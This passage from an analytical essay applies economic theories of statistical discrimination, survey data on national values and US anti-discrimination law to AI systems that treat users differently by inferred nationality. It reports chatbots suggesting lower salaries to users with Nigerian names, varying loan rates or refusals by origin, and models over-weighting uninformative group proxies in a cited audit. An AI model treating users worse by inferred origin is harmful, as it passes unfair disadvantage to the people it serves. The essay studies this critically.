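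An AI system's advice could create a group difference in this way, and in the salary case it could do so without changing anyone's incentives. If a chatbot suggests lower figures to engineers with Nigerian names, some of them will ask for less and get less. Salary data will then show that Nigerian engineers earn less, and a later model may learn this pattern. A worker who meets one employer with a low opinion of Nigerians can try another, but a popular chatbot would suggest lower figures to all the engineers with Nigerian names who use it.

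The small salary gaps in the experiments give some reason to doubt that this effect is large today. In the family case, current models may even have the opposite effect. If Indian users follow advice that is more individualist than other Indians' survey answers, the difference between Indians and Americans should shrink.

A system can also stay wrong because it never collects the evidence that would correct it. Onuchic describes a model by Che, Kim and Zhong (2019) of a platform whose ratings treat all sellers alike. If buyers avoid sellers from one group, the platform gets few reports about them, so even a good rating means less, and buyers have more reason to stay away. Similarly, if a chatbot never suggests to its Indian users that they move out, it gets no evidence of how many of them would have liked the idea.

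### Wrong beliefs

In the models described so far, employers' beliefs about groups are correct. Aigner and Cain defend this assumption by arguing that employers who misjudge a group will overpay some workers and lose ground to competitors. Bohren and colleagues think that mistaken beliefs are common and can last, especially where decision-makers get little feedback. They call discrimination based on such beliefs inaccurate statistical discrimination. Of the 105 empirical papers on discrimination that they reviewed from ten leading economics journals, only seven tested whether beliefs were accurate.

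Their own experiment is about nationality. They recruited 589 people in the US and India to answer 50 math questions, and 577 others to act as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles, which listed the worker's country along with details such as age and favorite sport. The employer then stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. Employers earned a cent for each correct answer from a worker they hired.

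| | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage offer | 30.71 cents | 32.85 cents |
| Average score | 37.01 | 36.36 |
| Average score that employers expected | 32.08 | 34.80 |

Employers offered Indians about 7% more, although the Americans did slightly better on the questions. The employers mistakenly expected Indians to score almost three points higher, which is more than enough to explain the wage gap. An economist who assumed that their beliefs were accurate would instead have to conclude that they disliked Americans. When the researchers told employers the true average scores, the premium for Indians fell by about half in the simplest comparison, and by about four-fifths after adjusting for other profile details and differences between employers.

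Different treatment alone therefore provides very little evidence of its cause, as an example using Phelps's rule shows. Let *w* be 0.5, and suppose one employer believes that a group's average ability is 40 and hires anyone with an estimated ability of at least 50. Applicants from this group then need a signal of 60. A second employer believes that the group's average is 50 but dislikes the group, and so requires an estimated ability of 55 from its members. They also need a signal of 60. If both employers require a signal of 50 from everyone else, no one could determine from their hiring records which employer dislikes the group, or whether the first employer's belief is true.

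Giving employers more evidence of the same kind can separate statistical discrimination from dislike of a group. With four test scores instead of one, an employer who has a low opinion of the group requires its members to average 52.5, while an employer who dislikes them requires 56.25. With enough scores, the first employer treats everyone the same, but the second still holds the group to a higher standard. Researchers could run this test cheaply on a chatbot by adding more evidence about each user and checking whether the gap in how it treats users from different countries closes.

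Another common method compares the outcomes of decisions. If approved borrowers from one country default less often than others, the lender may have held them to a stricter standard. But Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, found that this method can mislead. Applied to police stops in California, it indicated discrimination against White people in a third of the large agencies. Using an alternative test that looks for a gap in both decisions and outcomes, they instead found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities.

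The salary advice in the experiments is hard to classify for the same reason. The models recommended lower salaries to non-White users, which might seem to accurately predict an unequal job market. But Kearney and colleagues found that the same models recommended higher salaries to women than to men, which a model that simply predicted the market would be unlikely to do.

### The loan offer and the family question

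The loan offer closely fits the theory. The lender can't directly observe whether an applicant will repay, so it uses the applicant's inferred origin to improve its estimate. Two people with identical finances get different rates, and the one with the higher rate pays for other people's defaults. This is accurate statistical discrimination if the lender's figures are right, and inaccurate statistical discrimination if they are wrong or out of date.

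The rate could also depend on origin for a reason unrelated to repayment. In price discrimination, a seller charges people different prices for the same thing because some are willing to pay more. Suppose lending to any applicant costs 6%, but the lender has noticed that recent immigrants from one country rarely compare offers. It quotes them 11% and everyone else 8%. The lender is still using origin to make a prediction, but about how much applicants will accept being charged. More information about the applicants' finances would close a gap based on risk, but not this one. Economists usually treat price discrimination as a separate subject, and Bohren and colleagues excluded it from their review.

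The family question has the same mathematical structure as the loan. The system can't observe what the 24-year-old values, so it combines the message with what it has learned about Indians. But the assistant makes its prediction to help the user, who also wants it to be right, whereas in the standard models an employer or lender predicts for its own profit, and the worker or borrower would like a better offer whatever the truth is.

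The label arguably applies anyway. Fang and Moro's definition does not mention profit, and economists have applied the theory to doctors. Balsa, McGuire and Meredith (2005) distinguish doctors who act on prejudice from doctors who apply rules of probability because they are uncertain. They write that the second group "are doing the best they can, given the information available," but still call it discrimination. The effect on a person who doesn't fit the pattern is also the same. An Indian user who badly wants to move out gets advice meant for somebody else, just as a reliable borrower pays a rate meant for somebody else.

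Well-intentioned predictions can also be inaccurate. *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* warns that doctors may use patients' age, ethnicity or apparent education to judge what they want to be told, although none of these has been shown to predict it accurately.

The economic models all involve something that everyone wants more of, such as pay or promotion, so a worker can get less of it than an identical worker from another group. Advice that leans towards family is better for some people and worse for others, so Aigner and Cain's definition of economic discrimination, unequal pay for equal productivity, doesn't apply to it. A user who dislikes the advice can also say so and get a different answer, which a rejected applicant usually can't.

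The label "statistical discrimination" seems to describe correctly how the system reaches its answer, but it does not establish whether anyone was treated worse. An assistant may also serve interests other than its user's. The company behind it wants people to keep coming back, and advice that flatters a user's supposed culture may benefit the company more than the user.

The salary question is a harder case because the user does want a higher salary. Suppose employers make lower offers to engineers with Nigerian names. A chatbot that suggests a lower figure might predict the market correctly and keep the user from asking for too much, but it would also pass on the employers' discrimination to the person who suffers from it. A better assistant would give the figure for the job and, if it had good evidence of such discrimination, tell the user about it.

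### The efficiency defence

Some people defend statistical discrimination as efficient, arguing that a lender that ignores useful information will make worse predictions and that everyone pays for its mistakes. Economists have several replies, not all of which support the same conclusion.

In Phelps's basic model, using group membership to set wages does not increase efficiency. Employers who use it might pay two workers from different groups 55 and 45, while employers who ignore it might pay them 50 each. The workers produce the same amount either way, so using group membership only shifts money from one group to the other.

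Fang and Moro stress that this result is fragile. If there are two kinds of job and each suits different people, better predictions put more workers in the right job, and total output rises. This version is closer to what an assistant does, because giving advice doesn't divide a fixed sum among users, and advice that fits the user better is a real gain. The efficiency defence is therefore stronger for the family question than for wages in Phelps's simplest model.

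How strong it is depends on how much knowing the group improves the estimate. In the earlier example, the two countries' averages were a full standard deviation apart, a large gap. After reading one message, the system's typical error is about 14.1 points if it knows the user's country, and about 14.9 if it doesn't and half its users come from each. Reading a second message of the same quality, still without knowing the country, would cut the error to about 12. A chatbot can get that second message simply by asking another question, whereas an employer may have to pay for another test.

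The defence gets weaker once people respond to how others treat them. In a model by Lundberg and Startz (1983), workers whose abilities employers judge poorly have less reason to invest in skills, because employers give less weight to what they achieve. A ban on using group membership can then increase efficiency by shifting some training from people for whom more training costs a lot to people for whom it costs less. Lundberg and Startz did not think this would always happen, but they argued that when information is incomplete, using more of it doesn't necessarily make society better off.

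Self-fulfilling beliefs are a clearer source of inefficiency. In Coate and Loury's model, if employers expected more of the disadvantaged workers and those workers trained more, both employers and those workers would be better off, and the other group would lose nothing. Forcing employers to promote both groups at equal rates does not always fix the problem. Employers who still think poorly of a group may meet the target by lowering the standard for its members, who then have little reason to train.

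In some models, discrimination can also make an economy more efficient. Fang and Moro give an example, based on work by Norman (2004), in which an economy needs only half its workers to have a skill. Training only one group produces the same output for half the training cost, and a planner could use the savings to leave both groups better off. But private lenders and employers have no reason to compensate the untrained group, which may end up with nothing.

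None of these defences covers inaccurate beliefs, since a lender with the wrong figures makes poor predictions. Even when the figures are right, someone has chosen what to measure. Onuchic replies to the "efficient discrimination" reading that decision-makers can often choose how they learn about people, so a biased way of learning should not be treated as unavoidable. She adds that the theory offers almost no guidance on which traits should define the groups. A system could sort the same users by age, profession or home town, and Phelps's rule would work equally well for each. A lender can use the rule to decide how much weight to put on nationality, but the rule gives no reason to collect nationality at all. Under US law, the truth of a generalization about a group is not enough to justify relying on it.

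## How much nationality reveals about a person

A French citizen's nationality determines whether she needs a visa for Japan. Her values are harder to predict from it, because French citizens disagree with each other about family, work and religion. Under Phelps's formula, the more a country's people resemble each other, the more weight their average should get when predicting what one of them is like.

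Statisticians measure this by splitting the variance of a trait, such as how much people value independence, into two parts:

$$\operatorname{var}_{\text{total}} = \operatorname{var}_{\text{between}} + \operatorname{var}_{\text{within}}$$

The between-country variance is the spread of countries' averages around the world average, and the within-country variance is the spread of people around their own country's average. If every country had the same average, the between-country share of total variance would be zero, and nationality would reveal nothing about where a person stands on average. The share would be 100% if countries differed but everyone within each country agreed.

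### Estimates from surveys

Country accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the values that management researchers usually study. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who compared countries on four values: individualism, acceptance of unequal power, discomfort with uncertainty, and a preference for competition and success over care and quality of life. Depending on the value, 16–21% of the variation was between countries and the rest was within them.

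Occupation sometimes predicted more than country did. With only seven categories, such as clerk, student and top manager, it accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power. Country accounted for more of the variation in competitiveness, 18.5% compared with 12.8% for occupation.

These figures are rougher than they look. Hofstede's values mainly concern work, and the survey behind them originally had a different purpose. Taras and colleagues had only each sample's average, not individual answers. Averaging hides most of the disagreement between individuals, which makes countries look more uniform than they are. Differences in method between the studies can have the opposite effect by making two samples from the same country look less alike than they are.

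Studies of individuals mostly find that country explains a smaller share of the variation. *Differences in work values* (2014) analyzed individual answers on Hofstede's values and found about 85% of the variation within countries and 15% between them. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analyzed the World Values Survey, a large international poll, and two surveys based on Schwartz's own list of values. It found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues report that country explained on average only 2–12% of the differences between individuals. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used data from 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that economic preferences such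 as patience, trust and willingness to take risks also vary more within countries than between them.

Some of the variation within countries is error, because people misread questions or answer carelessly. *Differences in work values* points out that such errors make the between-country share look smaller than it is. If a quarter of the variation in answers were error, a measured share of 15% would mean a true share of 20%.

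Country also explains a much larger share of the variation in people's answers on some subjects than on others. *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"* (Saucier, Kenner and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 8,883 people in 33 countries, nearly all of them students, with 281 questions on topics from personality to witchcraft. Country explained about 10% of the variation in a typical answer, but 20–40% for many questions about religion, ethnic nationalism and everyday customs. The highest figure, 39%, was for how often people pray or attend religious services.

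The family question falls partly into this higher range. Country explained 31% of the variation in answers to whether children in "this society" generally live with their parents until they marry. But students were describing their country in those answers, and people who live in the same place should mostly agree about what happens there. For a question about their personal view, whether parents and children must stay together as much as possible, the share was 19%, or 13% after adjusting for how each person uses the answer scale. Knowing that a user is Indian therefore gives a system decent evidence about what other Indians do, but weaker evidence about what the user wants.

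One result seems to contradict the claim that nationality reveals little about people's values. In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) trained a program to tell from people's answers to the World Values Survey whether they lived in the US or in one other country. Across 59 such comparisons, it was right 95.5% of the time on average.

The program had up to 189 answers, and small differences between countries add up across answers. Suppose country explains 10% of the variation in each answer when we compare two countries. A program that sees one answer will then name the right country 63% of the time, but with 25 unrelated answers it will be right 95% of the time. An assistant that gives advice on one matter usually has the harder task of predicting a single answer from nationality, which still explains only 10% of the variation in that answer.

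### What a 20% share is worth

In this example, a system has to guess how much a user values independence, and we judge it by its average squared error. We assume normal distributions and that differences between countries account for 20% of the variance, which is higher than the share for most values. If the total variance is 1, the between-country variance is 0.2 and the within-country variance is 0.8.

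With no information at all, the best guess is the world average, and the squared error is 1. If the system knows the user's nationality, it can guess the national average instead, and the error is 0.8. Nationality therefore cuts the squared error by 20%. (The typical size of the error, its square root, falls only from 1 to 0.89.)

Now suppose the user has written something relevant. Each message gives the system a signal with a noise variance of 1, as large as all the variation among people in the world, so each one is a vague hint and not a plain statement. The average of *n* independent signals has a noise variance of 1/*n*. If the system starts with an uncertainty of *V* and combines the signals with the average as Phelps's rule prescribes, the remaining error is

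$$\frac{V \times \frac{1}{n}}{V + \frac{1}{n}} = \frac{V}{1 + nV}$$

Here *V* is 1 for a system that isn't given the user's nationality and 0.8 for one that is. After one signal, the errors are 1/2 = 0.5 and 0.8/1.8 = 0.444, so nationality cuts the error by about 11%. After five signals, the errors are 1/6 = 0.167 and 0.8/5 = 0.16, so nationality cuts the error by 4%. The first signal, though vague, halves the error of a system that has no other information, from 1 to 0.5.

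Even where nationality improves guesses on average, it makes them worse for many people. Suppose a country's average is one between-country standard deviation (√0.2 = 0.447) above the world average, and its people have a standard deviation of √0.8 = 0.894 around their own average. The world average is the better guess for anyone below the midpoint between the two averages, which is 0.224 below the national average, or 0.224/0.894 = 0.25 of the within-country standard deviation. If the country's people are normally distributed around their average, about 40% of them fall below that midpoint.

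The same steps give these results for other shares:

| Between-country share | Error cut, no signal | Error cut, one signal | Error cut, five signals | People for whom the national average is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 43% |
| 20% | 20% | 11.1% | 4.0% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 34% |

The last column again assumes a country one between-country standard deviation from the world average. In a country two standard deviations away, the 40% falls to 31%.

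Real systems will do somewhat worse than this because they also have to guess the nationality. The models that Miao and colleagues tested named the right country about 80% of the time after one cue. If the other 20% of guesses are for unrelated countries, the initial gain falls from 20% to about 13%. The surveys also mostly record where people live, so they may predict less about someone like Ani, who has moved between countries.

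A system can also give nationality too much weight, and the margin for error is fairly small and shrinks as the user says more. After one signal, the best rule in the 20% example puts 56% of the weight on the national average and 44% on the signal. If the system puts more than about 73% on the national average, its error rises above 0.5, and it would do better without knowing the user's nationality. After five signals, the best weight on the national average is 20%, and the system would do better without knowing nationality if it used a weight above about 28%.

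None of these surveys measured whether people repay loans or what engineers earn, so the 20% doesn't apply directly to the loan offer or the salary question. But the lender has the applicant's income and credit history, and the salary question includes a job description and ten years of experience. Once the system has that evidence, nationality should add less to its predictions than it would on its own.

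### Whether models get the weight right

So far, we have assumed that the system gives nationality exactly as much weight as its predictive value warrants. Language models may not do this. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) used proxies for a hidden group to test how well four recent models adjust to the evidence. The group was artificial, not a nationality.

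Each prompt described two simulated patients with a list of numbers under medical-sounding names, and the model chose which patient should get priority. The main test used twelve numbers. Eight always affected a patient's true risk, and the other four were proxies that tended to be higher in one of two groups. The prompt never mentioned these groups. It also listed 80 example patients with their risk scores, so the model could in principle work out which numbers mattered.

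The researchers then changed one patient's proxies to the values that patient would have had in the other group, and left everything else alone. They defined reliance as the resulting change in the probability that the model picked the patient. For comparison, they fitted a standard statistical model, a Bayesian linear regression, to the same 80 examples and measured its reliance in the same way.

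When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's reliance averaged zero. The language models' reliance was 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. For each point that the regression's reliance rose, the average for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by only 0.05 points. A repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 0.28, which is better but still far from 1. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when it should have been zero and 21 points when it should have been 23, so it was about right in the second case only by chance.

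Models seem to rely on useless proxies partly because they treat any rising scale as meaningful. When the researchers sorted the proxies into four bins, Qwen's reliance was 26.8 points with the bins labeled level 1 to level 4, and 10.1 points with arbitrary two-letter codes for the same bins. Claude's fell from 8.6 points to about zero. Reliance also fell for the other two models, though DeepSeek's drop could be due to chance.

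This makes it hard to say what the audit implies for nationality. A country's name is more like an arbitrary code than a quantity, so models might rely on it less than on these numbers. In a further test with real hospital records, swapping unordered categories such as the patient's insurer for values typical of another racial group changed Claude's choices by only about 0.2 points on average. But models also learn associations with country names in training, as they do with the names of insurers. In a test the researchers designed so that Medicaid (the US public insurance program for people with low incomes) indicated higher risk, switching a patient from a private insurer to Medicaid moved Claude's choices by 40.3 points, while the true rule justified 10.4.

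I read the audit as evidence against the assumption that if a model reacts to a group-linked cue, the cue must be informative. A model that gives nationality more weight than its predictive value justifies would be engaging in inaccurate statistical discrimination. An accuracy score might not reveal this, because the models' accuracy and their reliance on the proxies often changed independently.

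### Hiding the group

Hiding group membership from decision-makers who might misuse it, or hiding facts correlated with it, can backfire, as two well-known studies of race in the US show.

Many US states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, partly to help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such bans. The applicants were young men with typically Black or White names, some of whom had a conviction. Among employers that had asked about records, White applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban, and 43% more after the employers removed the question.

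The theory predicts a change in this direction, because employers who know less about an individual have more reason to guess from the group. In the 20% example, knowing nationality cuts error by 11% when the employer also has the one personal signal, and by 20% when that signal is removed.

The ban hid a fact about the individual but left the name visible. A chatbot would be in a similar position if its designers turned off its memory of what a user had said but still gave it the user's name and location. It is unclear whether the chatbot would then rely more on nationality, because the employers responded to the missing information, but the models in Wu and Xiao's audit hardly changed their reliance on the evidence when its value changed.

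In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues predicted college grades with and without each student's race, using data on Americans who were in eighth grade in 1988. Including race made it possible to admit a class with both better grades and more Black students.

This can happen because the same evidence may mean different things in different groups. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally able, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but a test scores everyone in the second group five points too low. A blinded algorithm that requires a score of 50 will admit half of the first group and 31% of the second. An algorithm that uses group membership can make Aigner and Cain's correction, adding the five points back, and admit half of each group.

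The lesson also applies to a lender whose repayment records show that some evidence, such as a short credit history, means something different for recent immigrants. Even then, the lender may not need to know the applicant's nationality. A short credit history means less for anyone who arrived last year, whatever their nationality, so the date of arrival would be more useful. The lesson applies less well to the family question, where the system usually gets no feedback on whether its advice was right and so has no record from which to work out a correction.

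Hiding nationality also fails if the other inputs reveal it. Liew and colleagues' program could identify a person's country from survey answers alone, and a chatbot with a long conversation history may have similar information. In Wu and Xiao's audit, the models weren't given each simulated patient's group, but their choices still differed by group because the proxies did. The researchers could detect this only because they knew each patient's group. A lender that deleted all records of its applicants' nationality couldn't run the same check.

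## Which US laws reach an AI system's answers

US federal law bans national-origin discrimination only in particular relationships, such as those between employers and applicants or lenders and borrowers. If a chatbot gives a worse answer to someone who seems Nigerian, federal law may not apply unless the answer falls within one of those relationships.

| Law | Who must comply | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
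| Title VII | Employers with at least 15 employees, their agents, employment agencies and unions | Hiring, firing, pay and other terms of employment |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders and others who regularly take part in credit decisions | Any aspect of a credit transaction |
| Fair Housing Act | Mainly landlords, sellers, brokers and home lenders | Sales, rentals, home loans and housing advertisements |
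| Title VI | Organizations that receive federal funding | The programs that the funding supports |
| Title II | Hotels, restaurants, gas stations and places of entertainment | Access and service |
| Section 1981 | Anyone who makes contracts | Making, performing and ending contracts |

The first five laws name national origin, but Section 1981 doesn't, so courts have had to decide which kinds of origin it covers. Titles II, VI and VII are parts of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

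### Employment and citizenship

Title VII makes it unlawful to refuse to hire people, or to pay them less, because of their national origin. It doesn't apply to a friend who gives bad career advice, even if the friend is prejudiced.

Title VII protects non-citizens, but not against a rule about citizenship itself, so Cecilia Espinoza lost her case in 1973. More than 96% of the employees at the San Antonio division that rejected her were of Mexican ancestry, and the company gave the job to a citizen with a Spanish surname. Justice Douglas argued in dissent that people are non-citizens because they were born abroad, so the company was in effect preferring people born in the US. The majority replied that Congress, not the employer, decides how hard it is to become a citizen.

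The U.S. Supreme Court set two limits on this result. An employer can't use a citizenship rule whose purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. An employer that hires some non-citizens also can't reject others because of their ancestry, for example by accepting those of Anglo-Saxon background and refusing those of Mexican background.

The second limit matters more for AI. Farah treated all non-citizens alike and didn't ask applicants where they came from. A language model that gives worse answers to Nigerians or Iranians in particular treats people differently based on where they come from, so an employer who relied on it could hardly defend the result as a citizenship rule.

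The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 bans some citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing. The ban protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas.

### Credit, housing and federal funding

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can't discriminate by national origin in any aspect of a credit transaction, including the interest rate. Regulation B, which implements the act, defines a creditor to include anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions or sets the terms. A company whose AI agent sets rates for a bank might therefore be a creditor itself.

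Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status where it affects their ability to get repaid. Under the official commentary, refusing credit to a non-citizen is not automatically national-origin discrimination.

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in selling or renting a home, in the terms offered, and in loans to buy or repair one. It also bans steering, which means guiding people towards or away from neighborhoods because of a protected characteristic. A real-estate company would face serious legal risk if its chatbot showed homes in mostly Indian neighborhoods to clients with Indian names and homes elsewhere to everyone else. The act also bans discriminatory statements about the sale or rental of a home. That ban applies to anyone who makes or publishes such a statement, so it could reach beyond the housing business. But it probably doesn't cover a general chatbot's opinion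 about which part of Houston is pleasant, because the opinion is too far removed from any actual sale or rental.

Title VI covers organizations that take federal money, including most universities and hospitals. For the chemistry question, whether it applies depends on whose chatbot the student is using. If a university provides a chatbot for coursework and it refuses to explain pesticides to students who seem Iranian, the university may be denying them part of its program because of their national origin. A student who gets the same refusal on a personal account has no claim under Title VI unless the chatbot company receives federal funding for the relevant program. Selling software to a university isn't enough, because the Supreme Court held in *NCAA v. Smith* (1999) that merely benefiting from someone else's federal funding does not bring an organization under this kind of law.

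### Public accommodations

Title II of the Civil Rights Act probably doesn't reach a chatbot, even one that anyone can use. Congress wrote it in 1964 for businesses such as lunch counters and motels, and it covers only the types of places it lists: lodging, places that serve food, gas stations, places of entertainment such as theaters and stadiums, and some businesses attached to them.

In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber sued AOL for failing to stop other users from posting anti-Muslim insults in its chat rooms. A federal court in Virginia dismissed the case, partly because it read "place of public accommodation" in Title II to mean a physical place, which a chat room is not. The court also relied on section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. A chatbot company would have more trouble using section 230,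 since its own system writes the answers, but the Title II argument would still help it. A federal court in California also rejected a Title II claim in *Ebeid v. Facebook* (2019), holding that Facebook is not a place of public accommodation.

Despite these rulings, Title II still covers a hotel whose chatbot quotes higher room rates to guests with Pakistani names. But private plaintiffs who win under Title II can only get a court order to stop the discrimination, not damages.

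### Contracts

Section 1981, which dates from the years after the Civil War, gives everyone the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. It isn't limited to a list of businesses or to employers with a minimum number of employees. A plaintiff has to identify an existing contract or one that the defendant's discrimination prevented.

In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court decided which kinds of origin section 1981 covers. Al-Khazraji, a US citizen born in Iraq, sued a college that had denied him tenure. The college argued that Arabs are Caucasian and that one Caucasian can't racially discriminate against another. The justices looked at what "race" meant when Congress passed the law, and found that encyclopedias of the time described Finns, Greeks, Jews and Arabs as separate races. They unanimously held that section 1981 protects people from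 intentional discrimination because of their ancestry or ethnic characteristics. Al-Khazraji could win if he proved that the college had discriminated against him because he was born an Arab, but not if its only reason was the country he came from.

Ani Sarkissian, the French citizen born in Beirut to an Armenian family, would be covered by section 1981 if she lived in the US and a company treated her worse for being Armenian, but not if the company objected only to her being born in Lebanon. Justice Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that this line is "not a bright one", because ancestry and country of birth often coincide. With a language model, it may be impossible to tell which of the two affected the answer.

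Section 1981 also bars at least some discrimination based on citizenship. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a naturalized US citizen said that Meta had refused to hire him because it preferred foreign workers on H-1B visas, whom it could pay less. Meta accepted that section 1981 protects non-citizens from such discrimination but argued that it doesn't protect citizens. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that if non-citizens have a greater right to make contracts than citizens, then people do not all have "the same right."

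Judge VanDyke argued in dissent that the law only guarantees everyone the same rights as white citizens, and that citizens as a group can't have fewer rights than citizens. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had also rejected a citizen's claim in 1986, so whether a citizen can bring such a claim depends on where they sue. The lower court had dismissed Rajaram's case in 2022, but a judge let it go ahead after it returned there, Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Platforms Loses Bid to Dismiss Citizenship Bias Case* (2025).

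Section 1981 is the federal law most likely to reach a general chatbot, because people who sign up for one normally agree to terms of service, which form a contract. Since 1991, the law has covered the benefits and conditions of a contract as well as the making of one. A subscriber could therefore argue that a chatbot that refuses her questions because of her Persian ancestry is denying her what other subscribers get for the same price.

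No court seems to have decided such a case, and customers who sued over poor service have often lost. In *Arguello v. Conoco* (2003), the Fifth Circuit rejected a Hispanic woman's claim over a gas station clerk's racial slurs because she had still been able to buy her gas. A user who gets a slightly worse answer is in a similar position, though a user the chatbot refuses to answer has a better argument.

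### California's Unruh Act

State law can go further than federal law. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles people in the state to full and equal services "in all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", and courts apply it to online businesses. The 14 characteristics it lists include ancestry, national origin, citizenship, primary language and immigration status, so it covers nearly all the attributes that federal law treats separately or leaves out.

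The act also protects people whom a business wrongly believes to have one of these characteristics. This matters for AI systems, which work with guesses. If a chatbot mistook Ani for an Iranian and gave her worse service for that reason, the mistake would be no defense. Winning plaintiffs can get at least $4,000 for each violation, even if their actual losses are small.

Plaintiffs suing under the act have to prove intentional discrimination, not just an unequal effect, except in some disability claims. The act doesn't require businesses to offer services in languages other than English, and it doesn't cover employment, which California regulates separately.

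*Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023) tested whether the act applies to an algorithm. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman looking for life insurance, said that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. One ad went only to people aged 25 to 45. Some advertisers had chosen such limits from Facebook's menus, but Liapes also said that Facebook's delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and sex to decide who saw an ad, even when the advertiser had set no limits.

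The trial court dismissed the case because it considered the tools neutral. The California Court of Appeal reversed, holding that a tool that expressly uses age and sex to sort people is not neutral, and that Liapes had therefore described intentional discrimination. Facebook's wish to show people relevant ads was not a defense, since the "quest for profit maximization can never serve as an excuse" for prohibited discrimination. Section 230 didn't protect Facebook either, because on Liapes's account it had helped create the unlawful targeting.

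The court ruled on Liapes's allegations and did not decide what Facebook had done. The California Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents Liapes. The case didn't concern national origin, but the same reasoning should apply to any characteristic the act protects. Facebook had already agreed in a 2018 settlement with Washington State to stop excluding users from insurance ads based on national origin, among other grounds.

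In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023), law professor Eric Goldman objects that the court went too far. He argues that a broad reading of the decision would put the entire ad-targeting industry at risk, and that the court wrongly assumed consumers are entitled to see every ad. The second objection seems weaker for a chatbot, because people expect an answer when they ask a question but don't expect to be shown an insurance ad.

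The first objection applies here too, because personalization could be unlawful if every difference in how users are treated counted as discrimination. California courts avoid this in two ways. They let a business treat customers differently based on a condition that anyone could meet, such as presenting a coupon. By analogy, a chatbot that gives an Armenian menu to anyone who asks for one should be safe, while one that picks the menu based on a user's surname is at greater legal risk. Courts also allow some distinctions based on personal characteristics if they are reasonable and strong public policy supports them. One court let a bank pay older customers higher interest because many of them have limited incomes and can't work.

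It isn't clear whether a court would accept cultural fit as a similar reason. A company whose chatbot gives Indian users more family-oriented advice could say it serves them equally well in a different way. But the company would have to defend a generalization about Indians, and the survey evidence suggests this generalization would be wrong for many of them.

### When the vendor is liable

Most employers and lenders buy their AI systems from vendors. An employer can't avoid Title VII by handing its hiring decisions to a vendor, and the vendor may be liable too, because the law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents.

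The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday instead of the employers.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a human recruiter. She wrote that doing so would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not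 be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40.

Lin ruled against Mobley on other points, finding that Workday was not an employment agency and that he hadn't plausibly alleged that it intended to discriminate. That left his claim that Workday's tools had an unjustified unequal effect, a type of claim that is harder to bring under some other laws. The case has never included a claim about national origin, but the definition of an agent is the same for every characteristic Title VII protects.

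Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, proposes a test based on how much of the decision the vendor makes. A vendor whose software rejects people before any human sees their applications is an agent, while one that only supplies a database is not. Software that makes recommendations falls in between, and under Chang's test the result depends on how recruiters use them. If recruiters almost never overrule the software, the vendor is in effect making the decision.

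Agents work under someone's control, but Chang argues that the right to control them is enough, even if an employer can't see a system's rules. The employer can override a rejection, turn off a feature or cancel the contract, just as a client can dismiss a lawyer without knowing how to argue the case. Chang's argument is reasonable, but no appeals court has ruled on it in Mobley's case.

California has already adopted a similar approach in its October 2025 employment regulations, which define an agent to include anyone who performs a function that employers traditionally perform, even if an automated system does the work.

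Three rulings in the summer of 2026 made Mobley's case more important without deciding whether Workday discriminated:

- On June 1, the court let Workday withhold its bias-testing data, which it held to be covered by attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a timeline of the case. Outsiders may therefore struggle to learn how a vendor's system treats different groups, even if the vendor knows.

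- On June 22, Lin allowed claims under California's employment law by applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that she also rejected Workday's argument that its liability depends on that of its customers, because California law makes an agent answerable for its own conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California too, so any hiring tools they run from there could face the same claims.

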